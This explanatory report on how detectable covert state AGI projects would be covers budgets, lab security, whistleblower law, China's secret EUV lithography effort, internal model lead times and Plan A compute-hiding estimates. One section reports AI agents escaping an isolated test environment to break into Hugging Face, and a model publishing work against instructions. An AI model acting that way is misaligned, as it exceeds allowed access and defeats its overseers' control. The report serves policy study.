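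Travel restrictions are also weak evidence of a covert project. In early 2025, American news outlets reported that Chinese authorities had advised prominent AI researchers and executives against visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Even without a covert project, a state would do this if it wanted to stop foreign companies from poaching its experts.

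Spending is harder to disguise. Scher and Thiergart expect a covert project to leave a substantial trail of purchases, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that financial intelligence could detect unusual hiring or chip rentals. It also proposes sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit for an illegal project and see who accepts. Stings would catch volunteers and also make real recruitment harder, because researchers couldn't tell who was behind a mysterious offer.

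### If AI does the research

AI systems already do part of the research at AI companies, and further automation would reduce the number of people who need to understand a project. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to IFP, the signatories claimed that the companies are close to automating AI research completely. They had a reason to stress the danger because they wanted the government to act, but they are also best placed to see the work.

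Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a possible outcome in which AI systems develop weapons for a small group, with no human workers who might blow the whistle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, however, says that even if AI did all the engineering, people could remain as leaders, overseers and the staff who build and maintain data centers.

In the example above, cutting the circle to 20 people would raise the chance of keeping the secret for three years to 94%. But the builders would still know where the site was, and the suppliers what they had shipped. A project that replaced its staff with AI would also need more chips to do the same work, which would make it easier to find in other ways.

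If a country rented automated researchers from a company, the company could see what it was asking them to do. If it took a copy of the model instead, some of the company's executives and engineers would know. Developers could also train the models to refuse to work on a project that broke an international agreement, and to report it. A state could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know why they were doing so.

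### China's secret lithography project

The closest recent parallel to a covert AGI project is China's attempt to copy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters revealed the project on December 17, 2025, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). Daily Sabah republished the full Reuters article the next day as *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025).

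China never hid its wish to make its own chips, and state media had named the official in charge of its chip strategy, Ding Xuexiang. But the state did hide a chipmaking machine, the Shenzhen laboratory where engineers were building it, and the names of the people who worked there. One former ASML engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. At the laboratory, he recognized old colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider effort, kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Employees on its chip teams often slept on site during the week, and those with the most sensitive tasks had limited access to their phones.

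Recruiters looked for recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers because they knew the technology and faced fewer professional constraints after leaving the company. The wider recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered help with buying a home and a signing bonus of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Two current ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020.

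Some of this was visible before the project became public. Reuters found the bonuses in government policy documents. A team under Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 an optics institute in Changchun advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Anyone who combined these records could have concluded that China was working hard on EUV, but not that a machine already existed.

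Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that a team had finished a prototype in early 2025 and that it was generating EUV light. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. It had not yet made a working chip. The main obstacle was the optics, which ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

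ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology, when the prototype was already running. He may still be right about a useful machine, since ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercially available chips. Western intelligence services may also have known more than ASML said in public.

The account rests on anonymous sources, and neither Huawei nor the Chinese government answered Reuters' questions. But it is detailed, and several sources support different parts of it. If it is accurate, China kept the prototype out of the press for most of a year, and the effort behind it for longer, even though thousands of engineers were involved in the wider network. The sources then revealed the location, the methods and a realistic schedule all at once, including information about progress that no satellite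 could have provided.

An AGI project could copy the lithography project's false names and separate teams. Recruitment might even be easier, because China already has strong AI researchers at home, whereas the lithography project depended on people who had gained their skills at a foreign company. Hiring only at home also gives foreigners fewer chances to notice a covert project.

### What the budget would show

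The US government publishes its total intelligence spending each year but keeps nearly all of the detail secret. In fiscal 2024 Congress provided $76.5 billion for national intelligence and $29.8 billion for military intelligence, a total of $106.3 billion. Berg and Ho's crash program would cost $122 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project. Hiding it in the intelligence budget would more than double the published total.

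A smaller project would fit more easily into the intelligence budget. A million H100e would cost about $18 billion, or 17% of that budget. Spread over three years, the spending could pass for an expansion of satellite or computing programs.

Congress funds secret programs by voting publicly on broad budget headings and putting the details in a classified annex. Most intelligence money is inside the defense budget. Congress funded the atomic bomb in a similar way, under the heading "expediting production", but committees with cleared staff now review the secret part.

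The law also says who must hear about a secret program, and the rules depend on what kind of program it is:

- For intelligence activities, the president must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully and currently informed.
- For covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad, the president can in extraordinary cases tell only eight people. These are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee.
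- For the most sensitive military programs, known as special access programs, the defense secretary normally has to notify the defense committees 30 days before starting a new one. The secretary can waive the usual reporting and inform only the senior member from each party on each committee.

A president would have trouble treating a domestic AI project as covert action, because covert action is meant to influence events abroad. The operations against foreign projects that Harris and Harris recommend could more easily qualify. A secret American AGI project would probably take the legal form of a special access program with the usual reporting waived. Perhaps a dozen members of Congress would know about it, not many more than the seven or eight who knew in 1944 that they were funding the atomic bomb.

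Those members would still have to find the money. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for the whole project, because the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. They suggest letting private investors fund the AI work in exchange for part of the returns, while the government pays for security and oversight. This would keep much of the cost out of the budget, but the investors and their lawyers would have to know what they were funding.

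They also want money that doesn't expire at the end of the year, so that a budget dispute in Congress can't freeze the project. Congress is usually reluctant to grant this because it would lose some control. If the request were for many billions, members who hadn't been told the reason for these terms would ask questions.

Classified budgets can leak too. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave reporters the detailed US intelligence budget for that year. China doesn't publish a comparable total for its intelligence spending, so foreign analysts have less to compare.

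### How well AI companies keep secrets

A crash program in either country would probably draw on people and methods from private companies, so its secrecy would depend partly on how well those companies keep secrets. Harris and Harris concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence told them the same. In their earlier investigation, a researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all its work.

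A former OpenAI researcher also told Harris and Harris about two security flaws that together would have let someone steal the company's most valuable model. He said managers left them unfixed for months. Billy Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* includes a response from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said it wasn't entirely clear what the claims referred to, but they seemed outdated. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had no part in the investigation, told Perrigo that Chinese intelligence is far more capable than the criminal gangs that had already broken into Nvidia.

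These claims are hard to check. Most of the sources are anonymous, Harris and Harris removed the most sensitive details before publication, and their firm, which advises the government on AI security, has some interest in the problem looking serious. But court cases at least partly support the claims. The "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* cites the 2024 arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. It is reasonable to believe that China has sources in some of the labs, but the claim that it knows everything is much less certain.

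If China does have good sources in the American labs, a secret American project that recruited from those labs would risk early exposure. The US government would not have a similar advantage, because its agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies in the same way. Harris and Harris report that some labs filter what they tell officials and try to identify employees who talk to the government.

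Aschenbrenner was just as critical of the labs' security, but he thought they could fix much of it. By his count, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets in 2024, though only a few dozen per lab needed it. He compared the labs with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade and can lose their advantage if an employee talks to a competitor for an hour. Those firms mostly keep their secrets, but they aren't the top priority of an intelligence service. Aschenbrenner thought labs would need government help to withstand that threat.

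According to Tschirhart and Stockton's *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), such help might require a project to vet staff for months or years, in addition to the secure rooms and constant monitoring that Aschenbrenner wanted. By some counts, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and the government might be unable to complete checks on many of them. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota.

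Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, replied that the strictest rules need to cover only the small groups working directly on the leading model. Most employees of a lab don't need access to the full weights. Harris and Harris add that many researchers regard the work as a calling and would accept remote sites and surveillance to take part. Both replies are plausible, and a locked-down facility could well protect weights and methods. It would be less effective at hiding the program's existence and location, because a few hundred well-known people all moving to the same remote place would be noticeable.

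The press has its own sources at the labs. In November 2023, Reuters reported on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI research project that later reports linked to o1, which OpenAI released ten months after the Reuters report. Internal decisions also leak. In April 2026, the New Yorker described a discarded OpenAI idea to have countries such as China and Russia bid against each other for its technology (recounted in Kanchwala, 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). That story took years to come out. Reporters tend to hear quickly about a dispute or new model that many employees know of, but a state project could threaten leakers with prison, which a company can't do.

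### What protection a whistleblower would have

Someone who wanted to expose a covert AGI project would have little legal protection unless they stayed within official channels. Employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. If they give classified information to a reporter, they risk prosecution. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but this doesn't entitle anyone to publish state secrets. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025.

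The European Union's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act. But it exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would hardly help someone inside a state project.

The draft treaty would go much further. It would cancel contract terms that stop people from reporting a secret project, forbid retaliation against them and their relatives, and offer them asylum. The International Atomic Energy Agency's rules for nuclear inspections have no such explicit protection, so an informant depends on the laws of the country they are informing on. For someone in a Chinese project, who would have no safe authority at home to tell, asylum would probably be the most important of these terms, and a rival country could offer it without a treaty.

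### The Chinese project that officials couldn't find

Human sources can also report projects that don't exist. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. When the officials asked for evidence, he reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof, but never supplied any.

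Officials looked into the claim and found no evidence of such a project. One of them later told the magazine that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". The story comes from *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it on a podcast with the law professor Kate Klonick (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). Kanchwala's summary of the claim includes no response from Altman or OpenAI, so the public version mostly gives the officials' side.

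China published a national plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. A rumor about a crash program could easily have grown out of that public plan. Altman may have believed what he said, but his claim was weak evidence, because someone seeking money for an American project has a reason to repeat such a rumor whether or not it is true.

The officials' failure to find a project doesn't prove there wasn't one, since American intelligence had badly underestimated Biopreparat. But a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have needed many chips and people in 2017, and nothing since then has suggested that China had such a program.

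*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that a search for covert AI projects could borrow from past searches for secret weapons programs, and cites a 2004 British review of intelligence on such programs. The review also shows the risk of relying on informants. After the invasion of Iraq, British intelligence rechecked its human sources on Iraqi weapons and came to doubt a large share of them, including some who had passed on secondhand reports. A source who has worked at a site and can describe it in detail, as Pasechnik could, deserves much more weight, especially if satellite pictures or purchase records match the account.

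## When the data center is known but its work is not

A state can hide an AGI project in a commercial data center that everyone knows about by saying that the chips there are used to answer customers' questions and concealing their other uses. Outsiders would know the project's location and rough size, but not its purpose or progress. A company could hide its progress from its own government in the same way.

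### What power and traffic show

The chips in an AI data center may be training a model, serving customers or running AI systems that do research. In training, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks and draw power fairly steadily. When chips serve customers, their power use rises and falls with demand over the day. Automated research uses many copies of a finished model, as serving customers does, but the copies also start their own experimental training runs. From outside, it looks like a mixture of training and serving customers.

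Someone with a meter on the power line might be able to tell a data center that only trains models from one that only runs them for customers, but a satellite that passes overhead a few times a day probably could not. The operator also has a commercial reason to blur the difference by mixing the two kinds of work, because chips that customers leave idle at night can be used for research.

Network traffic is just as hard to interpret, because text takes up so little space. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for about 90 years. NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours and produced roughly 300 billion tokens, or fragments of words, across all the problems they tried. At four bytes a token, that is 1.2 terabytes. Almost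 none of it needed to leave the building, but sending all of it out over those 88 hours would have taken an average of about 30 megabits per second, which a home broadband connection can carry.

Heavy network traffic suggests that a data center has customers, but the site could also be running a secret project, whose traffic would be hard to pick out among millions of customers' questions.

### Arnold's case that progress is hard to observe

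The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in August 2025 that rivals could watch each other's data centers closely and still misjudge how near the other side was to superintelligence. His AI Frontiers article, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, criticizes MAIM, the plan for deterrence by sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, relied mainly on compute, chips and data centers as indicators.

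Arnold thinks these indicators can mislead in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model architecture that didn't need an unusual number of chips or buildings.

Arnold's main example of a missed advance is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent much less on it than American companies spent on their leading models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Arnold cites a Cipher Brief report in which senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them, as it had many American AI developers.

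R1's algorithmic advances surprised outsiders, but DeepSeek had not kept the model secret. It had offered the public a preview of R1 in November 2024 and published the underlying model, V3, in December. Outsiders had about two months' notice and mostly underrated what they saw. They were also surprised because a company with modest resources had nearly caught up with the leaders, but it had not overtaken them. A secret project might do better than DeepSeek, but R1 doesn't show that a small one could take the lead.

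Arnold wants intelligence services to start tracking algorithms, architectures and data-efficient learning, along with talent and energy. He also wants states to agree on clear thresholds for action. The additions make sense, but the most useful ones are the hardest to see, and Arnold doesn't explain how a service could find out about them. Satellites can find a substation, but a better training method may exist only in some code and in the heads of a few dozen people. A rival would need a source among those people or would have to wait until someone published the method.

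He also expects progress to come in bursts too fast for spies to follow. The Navier–Stokes result is some evidence for this. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's model had been in training only since August 28, and its agents finished the proof on September 5. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that, by OpenAI's account, the model resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. The model presumably built on years of earlier work, but a rival would have had about eight days to notice the new model before it produced a famous result.

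Arnold thinks the work is also hard to monitor because it is spread across many places. At least a dozen American labs develop frontier models, some of them at several sites. He thinks monitoring is easier for China because security at Western labs is poor, while Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese companies publish many of their models, which lets foreigners examine them. Dispersal matters less for a crash program, because a government that pooled a country's chips and best researchers would leave its rivals with fewer places to watch.

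A spy who learns how far a rival has come may also learn enough to copy its methods, so the rival has reason to treat any spying as theft. A state that fears sabotage might spread false reports that it is behind. Arnold considers this rational even though it would make deterrence less stable. A government's own claim to be behind is therefore weak evidence that it is.

### Whether staff, security or compute would give the project away

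One might reply to Arnold that outsiders could detect a crash program without seeing its algorithms. A government that pushed hard toward AGI would have to move people, tighten security and take chips away from other work, and outsiders might notice each of these changes.

The staff changes could be very small. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a core team of three researchers who worked on the final push for two months. They relied on systems that many other employees had built, but those employees were already at OpenAI, so an outsider who tracked hiring would have seen nothing new.

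Tighter security is easier to notice, but it has too many other explanations to be good evidence of a secret program. Every leading AI company has reason to worry about theft and would lock down its research whether or not it was working for the state.

A company can also shift a lot of compute from customers to research without changing the building. Suppose it uses 60% of its chips for customers and 40% for research. It then trains a smaller model to imitate its main product, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model needs half as much computing per answer. The company can now serve the same customers with 30% of its chips and use 70% for research. Its research compute has grown by three-quarters, while the site looks the same and uses about the same amount of power. Customers might notice slightly worse answers. This would not be enough to hide a government taking most of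 the country's AI chips.

Once a model exists, using it for a breakthrough may take very little compute. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same unreleased model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. If all 4,000 attempts used that much, the total was 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. That equals one hour each for 12,000 subscribers, which is too little to detect in a data center's electricity bill.

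The best support for the reply comes from gossip. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, made a breakthrough on related problems on August 15. By September 1, OpenAI had heard rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Partly because of these rumors, it set its own model to work. Buckmaster and Alpöge then heard that OpenAI knew something, and when they asked, they learned that it had a team working on a similar problem.

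The news reached a competitor within 17 days, but it was inaccurate by then. The rumor was that the pair had solved two Millennium Prize problems, when they had solved a related problem about fluids. Rumors and staff changes are therefore more likely to reveal that a project exists than how far it has come.

### Why a lab might keep an intelligence explosion secret

Progress would be hardest to follow if AI systems did most of the research themselves. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that the resulting systems soon surpass people in every important field. The author thinks this is somewhat unlikely but plausible, and worries that nearly everyone outside the company responsible would have no say in what happened next.

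A company in this position would care less about customers, because its best models would be worth more for doing research than as products. It might fear that a foreign state would steal the models, or that news of its lead would make competitors try harder. It might also want to hide the work from its own government, which could slow it or take over the company. But the government might want secrecy too, and if it saw superintelligence as a decisive military advantage, it would press the company to treat the work like any other large military project.

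The author lists five objections:

- Companies may need customers' interactions to train powerful models.
- Foreign intelligence services would probably find out anyway, so governments would have less reason to insist on secrecy.
- Hundreds of employees would know, and some would talk.
- The chips and power plants are too large to hide.
- Investors will not keep paying for products they can't see.

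The most original idea for preventing leaks by employees is to replace most of them with AI systems. Human researchers work badly if they are locked up for years, recorded in every conversation and interrogated regularly, but a company can do all of this to AI systems cheaply, and can erase their memories as well. A few senior scientists could direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its junior researchers to other teams, to avoid a sudden wave of departures that would attract attention, and use AI to watch for whistleblowers.

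This assumes that the AI workers would do as they were told and that senior staff would go along with the plan. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would override their employees' wishes or reorganize so quickly. The author accepted both points but thought they made only a small difference.

The author replies, on chips and power, that the company would build most of its data centers before the explosion began, and that a site full of internal AI researchers looks much like one that serves the public. Someone might still notice that the company had far more computing capacity than its customers could be using. But to work that out, an outsider would need to know how many questions the company answered and how much computing each answer took, and the company could use distillation to reduce the computing per answer.

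The answer on money is weaker. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion could cost from $70 million to $2 trillion, a range too wide to settle much, and takes $10 billion to $100 billion as the main case. Private investors have financed projects of that size, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. A company could also raise money by continuing to sell weaker models or giving a few hedge funds limited access to better ones. But investors in a gas field know what they are buying, while a company that concealed its best models would have to ask for tens of billions of dollars on trust, or tell the investors and rely on their silence.

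The author has no real answer on foreign intelligence, which is a serious gap for a state project that would keep quiet mainly to deceive rivals. There is only an indirect answer to the objection about training on customers' interactions, which is that a company that sold weaker models would still have customers.

Employees could try to raise the alarm, but the author doubts that the public would believe a message such as "our AI is massively speeding up research" after years of similar boasts. One commenter suggested that a company could add to this doubt by planting false leaks, and thought that a whistleblower would need logs of the AI at work, its research results or a large set of internal messages to be believed. The author then became somewhat more optimistic that a whistleblower could be convincing. Another commenter pointed out that the evidence so far was against secrecy, because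 AI companies had mostly shown their best work in public.

### How far internal models have been ahead

At the time of the post, companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. Later evidence shows that companies use their best models before the public can, usually by weeks or a few months.

The best-documented early access to GPT-5 is that of METR, an outside research organization that tests AI systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR received the model four weeks before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in 2026.

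OpenAI has revealed several internal models by publishing mathematical results they produced. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows that the model was still in limited internal use two months later. At the start of August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, also from unreleased work. When GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI credited the model with results in similar fields.

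| Model | Earliest public evidence of internal capability | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | At least 4 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Six weeks before its announcement | Announced in 2026 | At least 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's Erdős model | May 20, 2026 | Still internal on July 20, 2026 | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | About August 1, 2026 | Early September 2026 | About 1 month or more |
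| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | September 5, 2026 | Still unreleased on October 6, 2026 | At least 1 month |

The last gap may be much longer. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), but has not publicly identified it as the Navier–Stokes model. If it is, the gap was 73 days; otherwise, the gap had reached almost three months by early December.

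Anthropic also has such models. According to *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题* (杨, 2026), Anthropic announced in August 2026 that an unreleased Claude model had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

All these gaps are minimums, and they come from companies that wanted to publicize their progress. OpenAI gained prestige from its proofs, whereas a covert project would publish nothing. The table shows that internal leads of about a month or more are common, but not how long a lead could last if the developer tried to hide it.

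Even a spy inside the company might learn of a breakthrough late. After the 2025 Olympiad result, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote in a thread quoted by Willison that people at a leading lab usually know what the best models can do "months before anyone else", but that this result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI too.

Published results don't settle how capable a hidden model is, either. OpenAI released many of its October proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. A rival can use Lean to confirm that a proof is correct, but not that one AI agent produced it from a single prompt, as OpenAI says of nearly every paper. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat that claim as unverified until others can use the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Companies also make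 mistakes about their own models. In February 2026, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had probably solved six of ten new research problems, then withdrew one of the six claims, as eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports.

Governments are starting to ask about internal use. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, require leading developers to report on the risks of internal use. Regulators would receive some of the most sensitive details in confidence, so a home government could learn what a company was doing, but a foreign rival would learn much less. Some of the rules also exempt research without saying clearly where it ends and everyday internal use begins. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, warns that companies may soon keep more systems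 entirely for their own use, and acknowledges how little outsiders know about the systems companies already have.

### When an AI system exposes its own project

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The breach alerted outsiders to an internal test they would otherwise have had no reason to know about.

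In an earlier, milder incident, the Erdős model posted its work on a public website against instructions during an internal test. Other developers used the work before OpenAI could take it down.

A capable AI system could expose a covert state project, though this is an inference from these cases and investigators have not shown it. The inference is reasonable because the people running a project can order their staff to keep quiet but may not be able to make an AI system stay within its limits. The risk would probably grow as the systems got better at evading restrictions.

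Both incidents happened at a company whose models worked close to the public internet. A state project could cut its data center off from outside networks, as Aschenbrenner recommended, which would leave an AI system far fewer ways to reach anyone. Even if a secret project's agents did break into a foreign company, investigators might blame ordinary hackers or a spy agency and never learn that the attackers were AI systems in a test.

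## Modelled estimates of how much could stay hidden

An intelligence service will probably have to combine several weak clues, such as an oversized substation, a few missing researchers and a gap in chip deliveries. It will rarely get evidence as plain as an AI system breaking out of its test. Forecasters have tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide without leaving clear evidence.

### Adding up weak clues

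The sum is easier in odds than in percentages. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and each independent clue multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the clues = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert AGI project. She then finds a large substation with no known customer (likelihood ratio 3), learns that several well-known researchers have disappeared from public view (ratio 2), and sees a sudden jump in missing chips (ratio 4).

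- The three ratios multiply to 3 × 2 × 4 = 24.
- The odds rise from 1 ÷ 9 to 24 ÷ 9, or about 2.7 to 1.
- The probability is 24 ÷ (24 + 9), or about 73%.

The strongest of these clues would have raised her estimate only to 31% by itself. Her estimate should also be 31% if all three reports come from one informant with a likelihood ratio of 4, because repeating the same claim adds no evidence. If she mistook the reports for three separate sources with a ratio of 4 each, her estimate would be 88%.

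Real clues usually fall in between. A commercial AI boom produces new substations, job changes and chip shortages all at once, so the three clues in the example could share an innocent cause. The combined ratio would then be less than 24.

The starting estimate matters just as much. If it is 1%, the same three independent clues raise it to only about 20%. A failed search also lowers the estimate. If a search would find 60% of covert projects and finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.4, which would lower the analyst's estimate from 73% to 52%.

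### The Plan A model

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030. The supporting work includes a model of how much compute one side could hide from the other.

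Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two countries would first take joint control of new chips by telling the few companies that design and make them to sell only to licensed customers. Inspectors from both sides would check this at the factories. The countries would then find the existing chips, most of which are in data centers too large to hide, and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Finally, each country would move its chips to data centers that the other could audit.

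A state that saw the agreement coming could set some chips aside first. The model estimates with 80% confidence that China, if it started a year ahead, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this result in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The estimate assumes that China is competent at diverting the chips and the United States at carrying out its side of the plan.

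"Unambiguous" evidence is a high standard. At 73%, the analyst in the example above would have strong grounds for suspicion but would not meet that standard. The United States might therefore suspect a project long before it reached the upper end of the range.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research and development. To work out what a hidden project could achieve, the AI Futures Project also has to estimate how much progress depends on compute. Its best guess is that an intelligence explosion would take six times as long with a tenth of the compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Most of this uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today.

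### Fitting the published figures together

People cite several figures from the model that seem to conflict. The table puts them on one scale by assuming a world stock of 200 million H100e.

| Figure | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden Chinese project in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
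| Upper end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% |
| Chips left over if inspectors trace 98.5% | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 98.5% is Alexander's figure in Astral Codex Ten for the share of existing chips that the two countries could track down. The remaining 1.5% is almost the same as the upper end of the interval, so it is better read as a cautious case than as the amount China would probably hide.

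The 500,000 H100e figure is an assumption for one branch of the story, in which China runs a covert project. It is well inside the interval but is not the model's central estimate.

The reader who quoted the median of 1.5 million took it to be the middle of the 0.1% to 1.4% range, and 0.75% is halfway between the two. But one author had replied that the 1.5 million was "before accounting for detection", whereas the range covers only what China could take without being detected. The median and the range may therefore measure different things. If the uncertainty in the range is roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, its median would be nearer 0.4%, or 750,000 H100e.

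The world total is also uncertain. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older forecast by the same group, projected 100 million H100e by December 2027 and growth of 2.25 times a year, which gives roughly the scenario's 200 million. Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year would give about 700 million by the start of 2029. The same shares of that total would be 700,000 to 10 million H100e. The hidden project would be much larger, but its rivals would have grown by the same factor.

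### Without an agreement

All of these figures are for a case in which two governments count chips together, with access to sales records, factories and each other's data centers. Today, states monitor each other without that cooperation, and the figures don't show how much one could hide under those conditions.

Outside observers see far less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered public data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and estimated that these were only 10–20% of all that existed. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 made up about 3% of the world's compute at the time. That is more than twice the upper end of the Plan A range.

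The 0.1% to 1.4% range covers only undeclared chips. Without an agreement, a state could also use chips in known data centers and would have less need to divert any. Even with an agreement, some hidden work might take place on declared chips. One commenter on the scenario pointed to a footnote that accepts the risk of a state disguising forbidden research as permitted work in the channels that inspectors monitor.

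### Disagreements among the authors and critics

The AI Futures Project says many of its team had "different intuitions" about covert projects while they were writing, and that it remains substantially uncertain. It thinks more work could improve the analysis a good deal. Its open questions include whether governments could act soon to make covert projects much harder, and whether anyone can establish early on that the theft of model weights is preventable.

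The authors are more confident about detection in later years. One of them told a reader that by 2040 in the scenario, the two countries are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without seeing its secrets. Even without these tools, he thought the United States would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100e, though he was less sure. Nobody has built these tools yet, and an author elsewhere in the discussion gives about a two-thirds chance that such lie detectors would exist in a world like this.

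Other critics doubt that the agreement would happen. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how each country could see and destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle disputes short of that. In one scene of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, make threats and yell at each other over a new training method. The essay also questions whether China would accept such an intrusive agreement. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and says that the lead may not grow and that Chinese leaders may not see it as a mortal danger.

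Its most relevant objection is that a dangerous AI project produces no clear signal like a missile launch, which radar can detect. Each nuclear power also knows that the other can detect a launch. To identify a dangerous AI project, a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree, and its rival might suspect it of using a doubtful finding as an excuse to cripple the rival's economy.

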